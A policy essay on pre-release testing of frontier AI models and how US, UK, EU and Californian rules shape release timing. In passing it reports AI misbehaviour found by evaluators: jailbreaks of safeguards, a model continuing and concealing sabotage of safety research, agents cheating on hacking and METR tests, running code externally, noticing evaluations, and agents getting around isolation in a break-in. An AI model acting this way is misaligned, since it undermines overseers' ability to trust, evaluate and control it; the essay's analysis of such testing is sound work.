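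AISI had less time with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. AISI called these interim results from "a compressed testing window", and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It had also spent part of the time adapting its methods to long tasks, so it warned against judging the safeguards by how long the jailbreaks took. The tests of the two models were too different to show that GPT-5.6's safeguards are weaker than Fable 5's, though these accounts may give that impression.

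Neither company says how many days passed between a report from AISI and the fix. Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, starting on 3 June, 36 days before the public release. OpenAI says it had mitigated everything they found by launch, so those fixes took at most 36 days. It made them while the testing continued, so they didn't need a separate 36 days.

Fixes also stop working as attackers adapt. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, took five days to adapt a jailbreak for an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards to the launch version. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for only "several days of continuous attack" by the best experts. A rule that kept a model off the market until testers stopped finding jailbreaks might therefore block it permanently. Regulators would have to decide how much effort a jailbreak should require, although AISI's warning about Fable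 5 shows that this effort is hard to compare between tests.

Transformer points out that, in their system cards, both companies credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI has far fewer people, so it may have found less. It may also have reported its findings privately, which an institute would have to do if it tested in classified settings and couldn't publish. Because either explanation is possible, the system cards are poor evidence of which institute is better.

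AISI also tests whether models sabotage research on AI safety. It found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise such work, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with no confirmed sabotage when AISI simply gave it research tasks. When AISI gave it tasks where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of cases and usually concealed this. Such tendencies would take longer to fix than a jailbreak, because a developer can retrain a classifier quickly but may need to train the model itself further and test it again.

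### When American testers go first

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

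News of the request came out on 24 September, and by 11 October the administration had reportedly reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again share models with AISI before release.

Testing one after another takes longer than testing at the same time, even if the amount of testing is the same. For example, the American review might take the full 30 days that the June order allows, AISI might need 20 business days (28 calendar days), and the developer might need 14 days to fix the problems an institute finds.

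| | Both institutes at once | Americans first, then AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 30 days | 30 + 28 = 58 days |
| Tests and repairs | 30 + 14 = 44 days | 30 + 14 + 28 + 14 = 86 days |

If the institutes test at the same time, the developer can fix both sets of problems together instead of repairing the model twice. If they take turns, AISI would examine the repaired model and could notice a bad repair, but 42 days is a long delay for that benefit when the American institute could recheck the repair itself.

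A developer can avoid the wait by skipping the British test, since it is voluntary. Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but still released it to those organisations. On 22 September, two days before the request became public, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these models but doesn't report that it delayed them. AISI seems to have missed a test, but the releases don't seem to have been late. AISI hadn't lost all its access to American models, since it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch earlier that month.

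The American worry about security is reasonable, because a model that is good at hacking is dangerous to share, even with allies. But Anthropic let both governments attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and nobody has reported a model leak as a result.

### Why a clear standard is hard to write

Companies want to know which test their models have to pass and with what score. Evaluators mostly can't tell them yet, partly because a score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test.

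AISI acknowledges the limits of the simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. The networks are smaller than real ones and have no active defenders, and the testers give the model a starting point and a goal. These conditions make an attack easier than it would be in practice. However, models would probably do better if AISI let them work longer, so the tester may not know whether a score overstates or understates the danger.

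Chance matters too. One of AISI's simulations, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a company network in 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, Mythos 5 in 6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7. Suppose a rule covered every model that succeeded in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run ought to escape, but the probability that it reaches 5 is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), summed over k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.37.

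Suppose a rule is meant to cover models that succeed at a task at least half the time, and testers apply it to any model that succeeds in five or more of ten attempts. The rule would wrongly cover a model that succeeds 40% of the time in more than a third of tests, and would miss a model that succeeds 60% of the time in about 17%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, those errors fall to about 3% and 2%, but the testers need ten times as many runs. A clear threshold is easy to publish, but making it dependable takes more testing, and the companies want less.

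AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often use other software, are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example. The agent could have made an enormous mistake along the way, and testers would notice only if they looked at every step. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each time testing expands, from a model to a system to several agents working together, there are more sources of variation.

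Agents also cheat on tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of the samples in AISI's hacking tests. During one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete on its own, but found so much cheating that it didn't consider the result robust. Testers can count a run with cheating as a success, a failure or a void attempt, and the score depends heavily on which they choose. Whoever writes a standard would have to decide in advance how to score cheating, even by methods nobody has seen yet.

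Another difficulty is that models can notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed the tests less often, which would be an improvement, or it may only have mentioned them less often. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

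The results also depend on what the developer lets testers see. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, so it advised caution in comparing them. AISI also found Sol's misbehaviour much harder to detect from its actions alone. Two institutes could run the same test on the same model and disagree because one had better access.

Evaluations are still worth running. Alex Mallen, who told NPR how hard it is to generalise from them, also said they provide "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. The immaturity of the science justifies only part of the uncertainty that companies complain about, because even before a government can say what score is safe, it can say who will run the test, what access the testers need and when they will answer.

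### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would test for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity risks and ways round a model's safeguards. It would cover open and closed models from any country, and Hassabis hoped it could become the basis for international standards.

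Such a body could help with two of the causes of delay. Developers would face less uncertainty because the process would be the same for every model, and the body could probably pay experts better than the government does. It could also change its tests as models improved, without waiting for Congress. PYMNTS suggests that a common process could make a separate licence for each model unnecessary. But if developers can't release a model that fails the tests, each model would still need a licence in effect.

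FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body without a similar law would have no power over a company that stayed out, and Chinese developers would have little reason to join. NDTV notes that writing standards and evaluating models are already core duties of CAISI, so the new body might add another set of tests unless the government assigned testing to one of the two.

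The administration considered creating such an organisation and circulated a draft executive order internally, but the effort had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing their own standards body in September. Elon Musk suggested that developers test each other's models and wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require frontier developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process.

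Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what the testers find. That duty would improve safety, but it is the part of testing regulation most likely to delay a release.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is the nearest the industry has come to a common arrangement. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

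1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it has no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards.

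Under the deadlines set on 3 December, the companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. CNA reports that they will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, when the minimum internal standards are due.

The accord is unlikely to delay a release directly, because the auditor examines the company's controls and doesn't have to approve each model. But it could worsen the shortage of testers. Six large companies have four weeks to hire auditors in a field with a few dozen specialist organisations worldwide, some of which already test these companies' models. Consulting firms could make up the shortfall, but most know less about frontier models.

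It also leaves government testers without a clear job. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press story what role those testers have if the largest companies are setting up internal systems and hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISI can test with classified knowledge of how attackers work, which a private auditor usually can't. But the administration hasn't said whether it sees CAISI's job that way, or how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

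### Testers who depend on the companies they test

The main objection to the industry's remedy is that companies would choose, and often pay, the people who check them. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest. A harsh evaluation could harm a product that Accenture helps to sell.

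An evaluator can depend on AI companies even if they don't pay it. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. The companies also decide how much time and access evaluators get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants a law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

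Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, replies that people with the necessary expertise will almost always have had some contact with the companies. Excluding them all would leave testers who don't understand the models. He is probably right about personal ties in such a small field, and evaluators can at least disclose them, as METR does. Financial ties are easier to avoid. An industry body could charge every developer a fee and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company could pick a lenient one.

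Reuel suggests that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could do some of the testing. Government testers don't rely on the companies for income, but they answer to politicians. The White House removed Burns, for example, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. An industry body would be better protected from political pressure, but its largest members would have more influence over it and could write tests that suit their own models and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

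## The European Union's AI Act: published duties without finished standards

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that any company can read, unlike the unpublished American framework. But much of the technical detail was still missing when the Act came into force in August 2024. A code of practice for AI models came out about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect, and the technical standards for high-risk products missed their deadline.

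The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, and for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The late standards concern the high-risk uses. Their delay created difficulties for companies that sell recruitment software or medical devices, but it is a poor explanation for the late release of a frontier model.

### Which models face the strictest duties

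Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers specific to those models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations).

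A developer can work this out before training begins. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25,

which is just over the threshold. De Mooy asked the American government for this kind of predictability.

The threshold is clear, but it may cover the wrong models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The number of operations is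 also a poor guide to which dangerous abilities a model has.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, offers companies a way to meet these duties. Using it is voluntary, although the duties themselves are not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, asks a developer to:

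1. Write a safety framework that defines measurable tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. It must be ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. Run quick tests at chosen points during development.
3. Before release, fully assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
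4. Have qualified outsiders test the model as well.
5. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again.
6. Give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead, by the day the model goes on the market.

Testers should work as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and guard against models that deliberately underperform. The testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The report has to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

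The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. A company acting in good faith can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. So a backlog at the regulator can't delay a European release, and companies don't have to guess how long approval will take.

Some duties continue after release. Developers must give outside evaluators free access and generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Developers must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

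### How many days the Code adds

Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods, the same figure as in AEF-1. They also expect developers to look for outside testers early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Doing one after the other would take eight weeks. But a company can advertise for testers while the model is still in training, which leaves at most four weeks for the first round of tests, plus time for any repairs.

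A shortage of testers shouldn't block a release either. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified may release its model without outside tests, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. This avoids a queue for testers but leaves weaker evidence, and the AI Office has to work out whether the developer really searched.

Developers may not be following the suggested timetable. The Code gives 20 days as an example, not a fixed minimum. OpenAI signed the Code, yet SecureBio got only four business days with Astra. Other outsiders may have had longer to test the same risks, but such short access suggests that the Code isn't yet delaying OpenAI's releases much.

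Outside testing is harder to schedule for frequent updates. A developer can skip it if a model is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed, apart from minor differences. This exemption helps with smaller, cheaper models but rarely with a new flagship. If a deliberate change materially weakens the case that a model is safe, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change, although it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. Companies that ship an improved model every few weeks can't easily spend 20 business days testing each one, so their release pace depends heavily on which changes they consider material.

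### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, aren't on the list.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also objected to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would sign, and considered the Code a workable way to meet the rules (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing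 legal uncertainty*).

Kaplan had a point about uncertainty. Signatories promise tests that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. That standard rises whenever research improves, and a company can't look up which tests would be enough. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act either, so the AI Office could still find a company noncompliant even if it did everything in the Code.

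Refusing to sign doesn't make Meta's position any clearer, though. The Act's duties still apply, and Meta has to find another way to show that it meets them, with less guidance. The Commission says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The refusal makes more sense as a response to Kaplan's other complaint, because Meta can now try to comply without the measures it considers excessive.

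Some of the vagueness is unavoidable, since evaluators can't yet say which scores are safe. The leaders of the drafting group suggested reviewing the safety chapter on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies would at least know when to expect changes. They would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases.

### Enforcement since August 2026

New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines.

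The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content.

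On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

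A European recall could disrupt customers as badly as the American one did in June, and developers can't tell from the phrase "extreme cases" what would lead to one. The rules do specify the first steps. A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline for the reply, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. As of early December, the office doesn't appear to have recalled a model or fined a developer under these powers.

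The office may not have enough staff to use its powers often. In 2025 the leaders of the drafting group wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and told the Commission to pay more and hire faster, as Britain's AISI does. The office now has a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Developers don't wait for the office's approval to release models, so a staff shortage would mostly leave reports unread and models unchecked rather than delay releases.

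### How a harmonised standard gives legal certainty

The Act's rules for high-risk AI apply to finished systems. They cover uses in areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The legal text is general. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but a company whose software ranks job applicants can't tell from this how to count errors or how many are allowed. A technical standard can describe how to measure accuracy and what to record.

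Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. The Commission then checks each one against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption of compliance applies only after that publication, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Code of Practice doesn't give companies this presumption, so a recruitment software firm that followed a finished standard would be in a stronger legal position than OpenAI or Anthropic.

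A company may sell a high-risk system without using a standard, but it then has to show in its own way that the system complies. Under some product laws, following a standard can also let the manufacturer skip an assessment by an outside body. If the standard is late, more manufacturers may need that assessment, so uncertainty about the rule can cause a queue for testers.

### Why the standards ran late

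The deadline for most high-risk uses was originally 2 August 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the standards work closely, writes in his newsletter that few people appreciate how large a task it was to write the standards. Hundreds of experts took part and argued about working methods, governance and who could participate. He adds that parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international standards, and that the standards bodies had limited resources and little time.

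In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that if a draft did well in its public consultation, they would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this step as exceptional and temporary. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Companies may also build their procedures around a rushed first version and have to change them when the second comes out.

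Governments were late as well. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states hadn't named their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The guidelines were still a draft in July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* shows. With the compliance deadline days away, some companies couldn't be sure whether the rules covered their products or how to comply.

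One of the first standards to be finished covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took effect 73 days after the original deadline. The last three months passed after the text was finished, so faster drafting alone wouldn't have removed the whole delay.

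### How companies got the clock stopped

In mid-2025 Mistral and other European companies campaigned for a two-year delay under the slogan "stop the clock". The Commission refused, but that November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 to back a delay to the rules. The Commission had proposed tying their start to the standards being ready. Members of Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, but those dates could again arrive before the standards.

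Governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. A cautious company therefore had to keep preparing for the August deadline until late July. The final dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
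|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay. They got 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, and the developers of frontier models got no extra time.

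In the new regulation, the Parliament and Council accept much of the industry's complaint about unclear rules. They write that delays to standards and national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They don't put a figure on the extra burden or on how much innovation the uncertainty prevented.

Suppose a company needs a year to set up its quality management. To meet the old deadline, it had to start in August 2025, before the public consultation on the standard had even opened. It can now start when the standard takes legal effect, in October 2026, and finish about seven weeks before the new deadline. But if a standard arrives after 2 December 2026, the company would again have less than a year.

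The postponement also makes job applicants and others affected by high-risk systems wait 16 months longer for protection, and it gives companies that prepared on time little reward for doing so.

It may also distort product development. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This encourages a company to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, even if a better version is ready. In that case the law would speed up the first release and delay the improved version.

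A shortage of assessors could still delay manufacturers. The amendments let existing product assessors check high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, until January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. If too few assessors have qualified under the AI Act by then, manufacturers may have to wait for assessments just before their deadline.

### One law for 27 countries

The Commission responds to complaints about uncertainty by arguing that the Act reduces it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in August 2026 that the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest". The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so a company can read one published text where it might otherwise have faced up to 27 national laws.

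This is a good argument for general-purpose models, since the AI Office alone enforces the rules for them across the EU. It is weaker for high-risk systems, most of which national authorities supervise. The Parliament and Council warn that without timely standards and guidance, countries could interpret the rules differently. Until the standards are finished, a company selling recruitment software in ten countries may have to satisfy ten authorities that interpret the same law differently.

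### Whether Europe gets models later

Some AI products have launched late in Europe, and critics often blame European rules. The best-known delays had little to do with safety testing.

Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months later than in the US, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information first. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Both cases arose under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Also in June 2024, Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open up to rivals.

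Apple later said it would delay some iOS 26 features in the EU, citing regulatory hurdles, according to iClarified's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice*. At the time, Apple was in a dispute with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act, including an order to make iOS work better with other companies' products.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't directly explain the delays of 2023 and 2024. Privacy and competition law can still slow innovation, and users don't much care which law delays a product. But postponing the AI Act's testing duties wouldn't have brought Bard or Apple Intelligence to Europe any sooner.

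One could test whether the AI Act delays frontier models by comparing the American and European release dates of models launched before and after August 2025. If the gap grew for models above the training threshold but not for smaller ones, the new duties would be a likely cause. The Commission is of little help with this comparison because in September it declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, as Cornelißen notes.

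The comparison could also miss a delay. If a developer spends four more weeks on tests for the AI Office and then launches everywhere on the same day, customers in Europe and America both wait, but there is no gap between the launch dates. Most leading developers signed the Code, so this kind of delay is at least as likely as a late European launch.

Europeans did lose access to frontier models in June 2026, but American export controls were the cause.

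## California's SB 53: developers publish their own testing rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law sets no test that a model has to pass and requires no state approval before release. The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models in advance either, but the European Code of Practice describes the tests developers are expected to run, while SB 53 lets developers choose their own.

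### Which developers the law covers

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is ten times the European threshold.

Computation used in post-training also counts toward the threshold. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 afterwards would exceed it. A developer near the threshold has to track its total, but it can usually tell before training begins whether the law will apply.

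Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties concern catastrophic risks, in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic used the same figures in the federal bill it circulated in October 2026. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

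### What developers must publish, and when

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review it every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | By the day of release |
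| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

A developer describes in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Lawmakers did not say what these descriptions should contain, so a company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

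A system card counts as the release-day report, and the big labs were already publishing system cards. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as a release, so a developer can send it to outside testers before the report is ready.

A company can be fined for releasing a model in breach of its own framework, but it can also change the framework. It could loosen a rule, release the model the same day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to 20 business days of outside testing risks a fine if it allows only ten, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing runs little risk. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, perhaps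 to limit what the state could enforce.

Anthropic expected the opposite effect. In a letter supporting the bill, it argued that without the law, competition might push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that the law would hold all of them to the same duty. This argument is convincing for disclosure, because a company can no longer save time by skipping its system card, but less so for testing, because each company still decides how much to do.

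### Incidents and penalties

The incident rules apply to models used internally as well as released ones, so they can cover harm that a release review would miss. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers only catastrophes; theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model, if someone is injured or killed as a result; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to elicit doesn't count.

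OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The attack injured nobody, and damage of $1 billion seems very unlikely. The agents got around the isolation OpenAI had set up, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the catastrophic risk had risen. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

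The penalty clause in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers. It sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%. Each day of delay would cost it about $2.7 million, so the fine alone would not give it enough reason to wait even one day. The risk of bad publicity might, as might the risk that an employee reports the breach, since the law protects staff who work on safety risks from retaliation.

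### Why California dropped the duty of "reasonable" care

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers to test whether their models could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to take reasonable measures to prevent it. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The bill provided for outside audits and a new state board. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences.

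The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "troublingly vague". At the time, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, and specified only that this didn't mean full or practical certainty. The firm pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. It accepted that courts could settle the meaning eventually, but expected a "chilling effect" until they did. More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator also complained of "vague language", according to Local News Matters (2024).

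Wiener then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", as the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* shows. Courts have long used "reasonable care" in negligence cases to mean the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The change made the duty more familiar, but a judge would still have had few established frontier testing practices to compare a developer's against.

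Critics also found SB 1047's scope unclear. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight organisations objected that the $100 million threshold depended on average market prices for cloud computing, although large customers negotiate their own prices. A developer that paid $90 million for computing with a list price of $120 million might not have known whether the law applied to it.

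The prediction about SB 1047 most relevant to release dates came from Representative Zoe Lofgren. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she warned that companies might "simply not release models in California", as Meta had recently decided to do with some systems in Europe. Wiener (2024) replied to her on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), addressed to the state senate, gives his reasons.

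| Question | Critics | Wiener | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the standard clear enough? | No, developers can't tell what "reasonable" requires | Federal guidance and industry practice will fill it in; waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating | Doesn't discuss the wording |
| Does the bill cover the right models? | It will catch startups as training costs rise | It covers only models that cost over $100 million to train | No, smaller models may be just as dangerous |
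| Will it drive companies or models away? | Yes, some will leave or withhold models | No, people said the same about California's privacy law | It might curtail innovation |
| Should California act now? | No, the harms are theoretical or already illegal | Yes, because Congress hasn't | Yes, but on the basis of evidence |

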